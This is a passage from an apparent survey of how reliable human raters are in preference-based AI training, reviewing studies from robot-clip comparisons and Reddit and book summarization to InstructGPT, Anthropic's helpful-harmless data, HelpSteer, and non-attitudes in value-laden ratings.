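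They then compared two methods of choosing pairs of clips of a walking robot, running each method three times with 100 comparisons per run. An earlier method, OPRL, picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, much as Christiano and colleagues did. The new method learns from earlier skips which clips look alike and avoids pairing them.

| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the rater stated a preference | 53% | 63% |
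| Stated preferences that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Final reward of the trained robot | 266 | 421 |

Out of 100 pairs, OPRL therefore produced about 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, while CLARIFY produced about 55 correct and 8 wrong. A comparison that could improve the reward model a lot is of little use if the rater can't see the difference between the clips. These raters had designed the study and knew the tasks well, so contractors would probably have done worse.

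In their simulations, Mu and colleagues used a program that skips any pair with a small reward gap and labels every other pair correctly. It gave a preference on 16% of OPRL's pairs in the walking task, while the human raters gave one on 53%. The two experiments didn't use the same pairs, and the program's threshold for skipping was arbitrary. Still, the raters seem to have given preferences on many pairs they could not judge reliably, even though they were free to skip them.

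Clips can also be hard to compare when they come from different stages of a task. *STAIR* (2025) addresses this problem. If one clip shows a robot arm reaching smoothly for a drawer and another shows it pulling the drawer open badly, a rater has to decide whether progress matters more than skill. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reduces this problem by showing raters videos of two robots attempting the same task from the same starting position. Raters also had to explain each choice in writing, and the paper reports that this made their annotations more accurate.

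### What raters believe about the agent

Two people can see the same clip of a car driving fast along a cliff and disagree about it because only one trusts the car to stay on the road. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's ratings in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

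People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The difference was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group.

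The analysis left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They also counted only answers given with extremely high confidence because, they say, low confidence on online platforms often reflects rushed or careless work. But the videos may have changed how confident people felt, in which case the filter could have created or hidden part of the difference. The finding would be easier to trust if the researchers had also reported results for all the answers.

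The team also used simulated raters to test whether wrong beliefs harm training. The agent had to cross a small grid with cliffs, and some fraction of its steps were random. When half were random, the agent's average return was −7.4 if the raters assumed the correct figure and −8.5 if they assumed a perfect agent, whose best route passes close to the cliffs. Underestimating a good agent reduced the return more. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.9 with accurate raters, but only 3.5 with raters who assumed that 10% of its steps were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels tested.

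Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical, unselected behaviour from the current agent before they begin. Christiano and colleagues had instead told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. That instruction leaves less room for raters' differing beliefs to affect their judgments, but a rater who follows it will also approve of reckless driving that happened to end well.

### Minecraft tasks without a score

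Most of these experiments used tasks with a programmed reward. The MineRL BASALT contests, which began in 2021, deliberately used tasks without one, set in the video game Minecraft. One task was to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The rules in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) let entrants use any feedback that contractors could give if they knew Minecraft and had at most half an hour of extra instruction. These raters would know the game well but have little guidance for judging what counts as scenic. The contractors in the 2017 study, by contrast, had clear criteria for judging simulations they had never seen.

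Without a true reward, nobody can calculate how often the raters were right. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the second contest's organisers turned human judgments into a ranking with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. TrueSkill gives each entry a single skill level and treats other variation as chance, so it can't distinguish raters with opposite tastes from careless ones. A single ranking can also hide differences between tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the first contest's three winning teams performed about equally well overall but did well on different tasks. Their order would therefore depend partly on how much weight each task received.

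## Comparing summaries of short posts and whole books

Summaries, like the Minecraft waterfalls, have no programmed score, but a rater can check a summary against its source if the source is short enough to read. Two OpenAI studies used sources of very different lengths, Reddit posts in 2020 and whole novels in 2021. Their models are long out of date, but the studies describe in unusual detail how the raters worked.

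### Training raters to judge Reddit summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used posts only from forums that a general reader could understand, and about two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The raters therefore knew the subject and could read the whole input. The criteria were less clear, because the instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of importance, but gave no rule for trading one off against another. The team expected raters to learn to weigh them through practice and feedback.

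In an earlier project by several of the same researchers, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. The raters often disagreed with the researchers, and the system learned to write summaries that only the raters rated highly.

This time the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters before drafting the instructions. They hired more raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

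Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, in notes the team called "naive interpretations". Someone who has just read the post can fill gaps in a vague summary without noticing, but a person who relies on the summary can't. The raters then read the post and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions were calibration items from a shared pool. The team used these to compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could discuss difficult cases in a chat room or on video calls with the researchers. The team also included the same type of comparison in most batches to detect gradual changes in standards, and the raters' preferences on it stayed fairly constant.

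The researchers defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, so they treated agreement with themselves as a measure of validity. This is reasonable when a project chooses its standard deliberately. But because they selected and trained raters to match that standard, the agreement figures partly reflect how well the training worked.

### How often raters and researchers agreed

| Who judged | Which comparisons | Agreement rate |
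|---|---|---|
| Raters and researchers | Pairs of summaries from one small model | 77% |
| Researchers among themselves | The same type of pair | 73% |
| Raters among themselves | The training data | 72% |
| Researchers among themselves | The hardest pairs | About 65% |
| Researchers among themselves | The easiest pairs | About 80% |
| Researchers among themselves | Pairs they had discussed | About 95% |

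The 77% agreement between raters and researchers is hard to interpret, so it isn't clear evidence that the raters had become more reliable than the researchers. On this type of pair, raters agreed with each other only 69% of the time, and researchers did so 73% of the time. If everyone made independent errors about the same correct answers, agreement between the two groups would fall between these figures, at about 71%. The 77% may be higher by chance, since the researchers' 73% has a standard error of 4 points, or the groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

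The hardest pairs consisted of two varied summaries from the same feedback-trained model. Raters agreed with each other on only 60% of these pairs, compared with 71% of pairs from a model of the same size without feedback training. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the true drop may be smaller. A drop is still plausible because a better system makes fewer obvious mistakes. A developer who repeats the training cycle may therefore see agreement fall even if the raters are as good as before.

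Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a close pair of summaries. A woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for wedding dresses, because she might cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of her worries but included doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three the second. The raters had to decide how much accuracy to give up for coverage, which more careful reading would not settle.

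### Majority votes and weaker raters

On training pairs with enough raters, the majority verdict of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. This is nearly all the improvement that pooling could have given, since the majority-vote formula from the section on agreement predicts about 78% if errors are independent and a researcher is as accurate as a single rater. If some pairs had been obvious and the raters had guessed on the rest, agreement would have stayed at 72%.

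The result is weaker evidence that the majority was right, because the calculation can detect guessing but can't distinguish correct judgments from shared mistakes or common tastes. If raters and researchers all made the same mistake on 20% of pairs and independent errors on the others, the predicted figure would be 76%, which is just as close to the observed 77%. The prediction would also be 78% if there were no correct answers and 83% of people, including researchers, preferred the same summary in each pair.

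Despite the gain from voting, the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more pairs. It also tried removing low-confidence labels. These were less useful to the reward model than high-confidence ones, but including them still made the model more accurate. Leaving out raters with low agreement rates did not help either.

This makes sense if the remaining errors were mostly random, and the team had already dismissed its worst raters. Filtering could be more useful in a project where raters are careless or where a group of them shares a false belief.

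### Does discussion improve judgment or produce conformity?

The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion doesn't measure reliability in the usual sense, because they were no longer judging independently. One of them may have pointed out a sentence the others had missed, or the most senior or most confident person may have persuaded the rest. Stiennon and colleagues had no outside standard to distinguish between these explanations.

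Chess has such a standard. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DeliChess*, asked online participants with basic chess skills to choose among five possible moves, first alone and then again after a group discussion. A chess program ranked the moves, and players scored 1 for choosing the best, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

Across 321 discussions, the average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. The group's score improved in 157 discussions, stayed the same in 50, and fell in the other 114 (36%). Discussion helped most on tactical puzzles, where the best move starts a forced sequence that wins pieces or gives checkmate. The average gain on these puzzles was 0.118, compared with 0.023 on endgames, which was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that a player who sees a forced win can show it to the others move by move, so they don't have to take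 it on trust.

Some disagreements about summaries are similar. If a summary says a man lost his job, anyone can check the post. The wedding-dress comparison can't be checked this way, so later agreement might only mean that someone gave in. The 95% probably includes both kinds of case.

A developer could learn more by having two groups discuss the same pairs separately. If the members of each group agreed with each other but the two groups often chose different summaries, conformity would be the more likely explanation. The developer could also write down what the discussion settled and test it on new people. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three crowdworkers discussed items on which ratings had differed and wrote guidelines for later raters. The later raters had not taken part, so social pressure within the discussion could not directly affect them.

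Projects should at least publish how much raters agreed before they discussed their judgments. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. About 30% described how they resolved disagreements, and 17% of those used a consensus process. Mei and colleagues suggest that papers using consensus may not need to report an agreement figure. But the original disagreement shows how much the final labels depend on who took part in the discussion, and readers can't recover it from the agreed labels alone.

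### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7, using instructions adapted for news.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Reddit examples only | 127 | 4.41 |
| Same-sized model trained on Reddit with human feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
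| Same-sized model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Summaries that came with the articles | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback-trained model nearly matched the model trained on news, although its summaries were much shorter. Its reward model, also trained only on Reddit comparisons, agreed with a rater on 66.5% of news pairs, while two raters agreed with each other on 66.9%. The preferences learned from Reddit summaries evidently applied to news as well, though the tasks are fairly similar, since both require a brief and faithful account of a text that a general reader can understand.

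The raters' high scores for the first three sentences surprised the researchers, who checked a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points above the supplied summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The supplied summaries were probably first written as highlights for website visitors who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable. If the project had used the supplied summaries as gold labels, it would have marked good raters as wrong.

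The reward model did worse on summaries that a system had produced specifically to score highly. Light training against an earlier version of the reward model improved the summaries, but with stronger training raters liked them less, and eventually the model gave higher scores to the summaries that raters liked less. The final reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher at most 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

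### Splitting a book into a tree of summaries

The procedure for Reddit depends on raters reading the source, but a novel takes too long to read. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the Reddit study, found that raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. The team therefore used task decomposition, dividing the task into smaller ones whose answers help with the original task.

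A fixed program first cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins groups of these summaries together, and the model summarises each group. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. The result is a tree, usually with four levels:

| Level | What the model summarises | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 tokens |
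| 1 | 10–13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 level-1 summaries | A few | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The level-2 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The model also receives earlier summaries from the same stage of the tree, which give it background for a passage from the middle of the book. One model does all the tasks, because each involves shortening a text.

Raters compared two summaries of the same input at one point in the tree. At level 0, they took about two and a half minutes to read the passage and a minute and a half to make each comparison. At higher levels, they read the model's lower-level summaries instead of the book and judged only whether the new summary was faithful to them.

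To deal with length, the team also had raters treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which of the two had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the scores, whereas it had substantially complicated the Reddit study.

To test the final system, researchers assigned two raters to each of 40 popular books from 2020. Both raters read the book, wrote their own summaries, and scored summaries from several models. They agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time. This doesn't show that whole books are easier to judge than Reddit posts, even for raters who know the books well. The models ranged from weak to strong, so many pairs would have been easy to compare, while many Reddit comparisons used two summaries from the same model.

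The best model's summaries were still much worse on average than the raters' own. Just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Its summaries of non-fiction did better than those of novels. Raters reported that the model often confused characters, concentrated on the early parts of a book, or missed its main point; one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he was president.

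One version of the model was trained only on the first level-1 summary and the passages below it, yet it summarized whole books about as well as a version trained on every level of the tree. The similarity of the tasks at different levels probably helped. A later version with more training on the full tree did worse, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug.

### Errors that raters cannot see from a passage

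Whole-book summaries received much lower scores than the summaries at any single point in the tree. Errors compound because each level works from the output of the one below. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping an important fact, the fact would have a 66% chance of surviving four levels, even though a rater at any one level would see such facts kept nine times out of ten.

The model's errors also made the raters less reliable. Raters agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent, because a confusing input leaves each rater to guess what happened. Comparisons near the top of the tree were therefore noisier training data.

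Missing context can cause an error even when everyone follows the procedure. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model, working from the passage alone, wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only the same passage would have had no reason to object.

Decomposition therefore made the task more structured by removing some of the information raters needed. This matters less when the parts of a task are independent, but the parts of a novel often aren't. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end. In other novels, a growing resentment may appear in dozens of remarks that are each too minor for a summary. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the book with the lower-level summaries as a guide, which could have caught some of these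 errors. They decided against it because the model couldn't process enough text and the raters' work would have been harder.

### Judging long documents since 2021

Current models can process an entire novel at once, but raters are no faster than they were. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites a cost of $200 to $250 and 10 hours of work for each book, not counting the time to read it. Its method gives the model evidence from the source text when it merges partial summaries, which generally made the final summaries more faithful. This directly addresses the kind of mistake in the *Pride and Prejudice* summary. However, the paper checked its automatic scores against human judgments for only one book, because hiring several people to read more would have been too expensive.

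Narrow questions can produce very high agreement, even about novels. *LongNovel* (2026) employed 16 raters who specialised in Chinese language and literature to look for invented or incorrect statements in summaries. The raters had no strict time limit and had to identify each faulty sentence and explain the fault. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including invented events. These raters had more relevant training than OpenAI's, and their task was easier to check. Either or both could explain the higher agreement. They also did not have to decide whether a summary captured what mattered in the novel.

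Even yes-or-no questions about a long document can be difficult. For their review, Mei and colleagues asked three contributors who were used to reading research papers whether each paper reported details such as the raters' pay. After three weeks of training, the contributors matched the two lead authors' agreed answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51) in a test covering only five papers. The information could appear anywhere in a paper or its appendix, and the contributors had to use some judgment to decide whether a passing remark counted as reporting.

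In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), ten raters used a reference answer to score answers to questions about whole books from 1 to 10. They ranked the answers similarly, but some deducted more than others for incomplete or incorrect parts. This lowers agreement on the scores, but it would do little harm to a reward model trained on comparisons, since a strict rater is strict with both answers in a comparison.

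Raters differed more sharply in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of long documents containing text and tables. Three raters independently scored individual claims. On the dimension with the highest agreement, all three gave the same score 74.8% of the time and were within one point of each other 80.6% of the time, so when they disagreed, the gap was usually two points or more. Differences in strictness would tend to produce smaller gaps, so some raters may have missed an error or failed to find the evidence for a claim. If so, showing them the relevant part of the source would help more than further training on the scale.

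Training and expertise also seem to matter for shorter texts. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares the raters in SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. Experts agreed with each other considerably more than crowdworkers did on how the systems ranked for relevance. Each ranking combines scores from many summaries, which should cancel much of the random error, so the crowdworkers may have differed from each other in what they considered relevant.

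It is hard to say how typical these results are. Mei and colleagues reviewed papers on long texts and found that only 51% of those with more than one rater reported any measure of agreement. The papers most often used three raters, and none calculated in advance how many judgments it would need to detect a difference.

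## Choosing the better chatbot answer

A rater who compares two summaries can check them against the source. But people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to quantum physics, and the rater usually has no text to check the answers against. The instructions also often define "better" only loosely.

### Screened raters at OpenAI

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, mostly on prompts from its customers. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Applicants had to write good replies to delicate prompts. They also had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a loose cut-off of 75% agreement.

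The raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but these are not independent. If three of the nine answers contain a false statement that the rater believes, that belief can affect 18 of the comparisons. Most prompts went to a single rater, so nobody else's ranking could offset the mistake.

OpenAI's raters who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A held-out group from the same suppliers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The margins of error are too small to explain the gap, and Ouyang and colleagues don't say why the unscreened raters agreed more. The held-out group may have judged easier pairs, because it compared finished models of very different quality.

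The two groups may also have followed different priorities. During training, raters put helpfulness first, while in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, but this was an easy test because the largest InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3. In a harder test, reward models trained on four of five groups of training raters predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the raters shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and the models would also have learned any mistakes the groups had in common.

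OpenAI generally told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The agreement figures therefore leave out many tasks that raters recognised as unfamiliar.

Errors can come from raters following their instructions. OpenAI asked its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this answer.

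### Anthropic's undefined "helpful"

The AI company Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters were allowed to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They held their own conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The basic design had two tasks. In one, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, and in the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

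Anthropic's raters had written the questions themselves, so they knew what they were asking. This gave them an advantage over OpenAI's raters, who had to guess what a customer wanted. Anthropic's team also chose conversation because it is familiar and people's intuitions about it are easy to collect.

The researchers looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and selected raters by how sophisticated and varied their messages were, not by the quality of their choices. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking.

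Researchers and raters later agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and the team suspected the sample was unusually difficult. But the dataset excluded comparisons where the rater had stated only the weakest preference, so the raters had claimed to see a real difference in all 320.

Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Pooling thousands of choices had probably reduced the raters' random errors, but it could not remove errors they shared. For example, Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers had told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

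The reward model showed a similar weakness on a separate test written by the researchers. It was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers explained American presidential elections in detail but gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win. The alternative answer said "I don't know" and suggested a web search. People wrote the test answers, so they may have differed from anything in the training data, but a rater who didn't know the number of electors could easily make the same choice.

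### Rating answers singly and in pairs

Raters may disagree about an answer because the item is ambiguous, because the task is badly designed, or because the raters themselves differ. Xu and Jurgens classify disagreement by these three sources and note that they can interact. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to separate them by having the same people judge the same Anthropic conversations in two formats.

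The study used 360 pairs of replies from the helpful half of the data and 360 from the harmless half. The 33 students had an hour of interactive training, with examples of helpful, harmful and invented answers. In the single format, they rated the "quality" of one reply from 1 to 5. In the paired format, they either chose the better reply and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose "none", which gives a score from −2 to +2. Each item had two raters, who judged it in both formats.

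| | Single ratings | Paired ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the original scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa on which reply was better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Items on which the raters were 3 or more points apart | 9.8% | 13% |
| Weighted kappa without those items | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The 0.48 for single ratings and the 0.43 for preferences aren't directly comparable, because the first is about the quality of one reply and the second is about the difference between two. When the researchers converted the single ratings into preferences, the two formats were almost equally reliable.

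Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if its two raters' scores differed by at least 3 points. If some items are ambiguous by nature, the same ones should be ambiguous in both formats. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other (an overlap of 0.25). They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

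The overlap shows that a disagreement between two raters doesn't prove that an item is ambiguous. Deleting such items raises kappa, as the table shows, but it would do so even if the disagreements were accidental. If the project had used the other format, it would have deleted mostly different items.

It is less clear that the format caused the difference. If the items flagged in one format were unrelated to those flagged in the other, the overlap would still be about 0.11 to 0.15 by chance, depending on how one counts the two replies in a pair. The observed overlap of 0.25 is higher, so the items themselves had some effect. But two raters are too few to identify ambiguous items reliably. Suppose 40% of items were ambiguous in any format, and two raters disagreed strongly on a random quarter of them each time. Each format would flag 10% of all items, and the overlap would be 0.25 even though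 the format made no difference.

A control group that used the same format twice would help settle this, since raters often change their minds when they see an item again. More raters per item would help too. The instructions were also deliberately generic, to encourage personal interpretations of "quality". A project with detailed criteria might find that the remaining disagreements cluster on the same items, because fewer disagreements would come from raters reading the question differently.

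### Checking labels with a committee of reward models

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the Anthropic labels on a much larger scale. It scored each pair of replies with eight existing reward models and counted how many gave a higher score to the reply the original rater chose.

| Models that agreed with the rater | Helpful half | Harmless half | All data |
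|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Over 25% of the labels agreed with three models or fewer. Yeh and colleagues interpret this as serious unreliability, but the figure depends on how good the committee of models is.

Five of the committee's eight reward models were trained partly on the Anthropic data, according to the appendix of Yeh and colleagues' paper. This weakens their argument that outside reward models are less likely to have absorbed the dataset's errors. Those five may have learned to repeat some of the raters' mistakes, which would make the labels look better than they are.

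The models also weren't independent of each other. At least seven had trained on UltraFeedback or Nectar, two datasets labelled by GPT-4. Where GPT-4's preferences differ from people's, several models could disagree with the same reasonable human label, which would make the human labels look less reliable than they are.

The models were also weak on difficult comparisons. Yeh and colleagues chose them for their high scores on RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers. All eight scored at least 96.9% on its ordinary chat questions, but they averaged only about 62% on the hard ones. Their scores on those ranged from 50.7% to 76.8%, with the lowest close to guessing. If eight models were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors, at least five would disagree with a correct label 14% of the time. Shared errors would probably raise that figure. Wang,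 Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 had determined some of the "correct" answers to the hard questions.

Yeh and colleagues compared the committee with people by having three new raters judge 40 pairs from each row of the table. The raters could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They supported the original label more often when more models had supported it, so the committee's votes carry some information.

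When no model agreed with the label, the original rater had often made a mistake. For example, one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater chose a reply that suggested talking to the dog about it over one that recommended a dog bed and toys. Of the cases in this group where the new raters also rejected the original choice, 64% were mistakes of this kind. If that sample is typical, clear mistakes in this group make up less than 5% of the whole dataset.

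Labels that got one to three of the committee's votes are harder to call errors. When a user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, one reply was "I don't really know" and the other asked which type of dog the user had in mind. A rater forced to choose between them could only pick arbitrarily. The new raters often answered "both are bad" in the harmless half, which helps explain why the committee split so often there. Yeh and colleagues recommend offering a "both are bad" option when collecting labels.

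They also cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that no model supported and removing weakly supported pairs from the harmless half. A chatbot trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original in 77 of 100 test conversations. But GPT-4o judged the responses, and the committee was trained partly on GPT-4's labels, so the result may show that cleaning brought the data closer to the preferences of OpenAI's models. A comparison judged by humans would be more convincing.

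*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own decisions, illustrates the same difficulty. In the study, 468 online workers scored 900 chatbot replies. OpenAI's o3 model matched their average score better (alpha 0.583) than a typical worker matched the average of the others (0.320). The researchers tended to agree with o3 when they inspected cases where it and the workers differed, perhaps because the workers lacked knowledge or time. As the section on agreement explained, a model can match the average rater this well without being more accurate. The researchers' own inspection is therefore more relevant evidence, although it was informal.

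### Different tastes and different readings

Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement (see the background section). Formatting contributed to 20% of the divided pairs sampled from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. Requests with more than one sensible reading contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. For example, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is database software. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A database expert could understand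 both answers and still not know which one the user wanted.

Technical level is a similar problem, and contributed to 10% in each collection. When someone asks what Schrödinger's cat means, the better explanation depends on how much physics they know. The rater can't tell this from the question, and may choose the explanation that suits their own knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the answers, while Yeh and colleagues had their new raters explain each verdict. These explanations also suggest that the disagreements came mostly from taste and judgment. Of the cases where the three raters did not agree, 37% involved different thresholds, as when one rater thought both answers were bad and another found one just good enough. Another 29% involved different criteria, and 28% involved questions with no common answer, such as requests for travel tips. Only 2% were clear mistakes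 by the original rater.

More careful raters would do little to reduce these disagreements. Asking the user a follow-up question would help with some of them, and so would a reward model that represents disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. These models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to correctly tell a pair of answers that raters disagreed about from a pair they agreed about.

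### Agreement by subject

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, reports how often human raters agreed on 11 types of task. Four of the 16 raters judged each pair of answers. All 16 had university degrees and had judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly in a qualification test. They agreed with one another 67.0% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. A single overall rate can therefore hide large differences between types of task, even when the same people do all the rating.

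HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, matched raters to subjects. Science raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed experience as software engineers, and raters working in languages other than English had to be fluent in them. General questions had no such requirement. Raters could search the web but not use a chatbot, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

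| Subject | Number of pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.857 |

These values are far above the others in this section, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points.

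This filter would produce a high kappa even if raters were only guessing. If three raters each picked one of the six scores at random, about 28% of pairs would pass the filter, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. In nine out of ten of those pairs, all three raters would have favoured the same answer by chance. With five raters, the filter would never drop a pair for disagreement, because at least three of the five ratings must favour the same answer, and those can't be more than 2 points apart.

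NVIDIA's raters were surely not guessing, but the kappa of 0.878 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2-Preference is no evidence of that, because the data were filtered. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389 from all the ratings in HelpSteer2, its predecessor. Filtering probably explains most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because raters gave their preferences differently in the two collections.

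The filter also makes it impossible to tell whether specialists agreed more than generalists would have. The ratings for other languages came from a different supplier, and more of them were close to the middle of the scale, so the lower figure for those languages may have nothing to do with the raters' ability. Even if the typical gap between raters had been the same as for general questions, the narrower spread of ratings would have reduced kappa from 0.896 to about 0.85.

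To find out what expertise contributes, a project would need to give the same pairs to specialists and generalists and publish the unfiltered ratings. Specialists might disagree more often because they notice problems that others miss, so the project should also include some questions with known answers.

*SciArena* (2025) has researchers submit their own questions about the scientific literature, read long answers from two models side by side, and vote for one. Because they wrote the questions, they have less guessing to do about what the asker meant. However, a researcher who needs to ask what recent papers have found may not know enough about them to notice when an answer leaves out an important one.

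## Rating harm and contested topics

Raters who disagree about a chatbot's answer may have different tastes or read the request differently, but they still have opinions to report. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings of how harmful a request is, or of whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement, may not express a preference at all. They looked for evidence in two existing datasets.

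### The argument that some ratings are not preferences

RLHF assumes that raters have preferences, that the rating task captures them, and that pooling recovers the right signal when raters disagree. Many critics question the pooling. Ghafouri and colleagues question the two earlier assumptions, and their argument has four premises:

1. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion.
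2. People often form a preference while answering, so the wording and context affect it.
3. Rating chatbots on value-laden questions creates the same conditions.
4. A genuine preference stays roughly the same when someone asks an equivalent question.

They conclude that developers should test ratings for consistency before deciding how to combine them.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same policy questions months apart, the correlation between their answers was close to zero for many people and issues. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. But a low correlation doesn't prove that people had no opinion, because they may have read a vague question differently each time.

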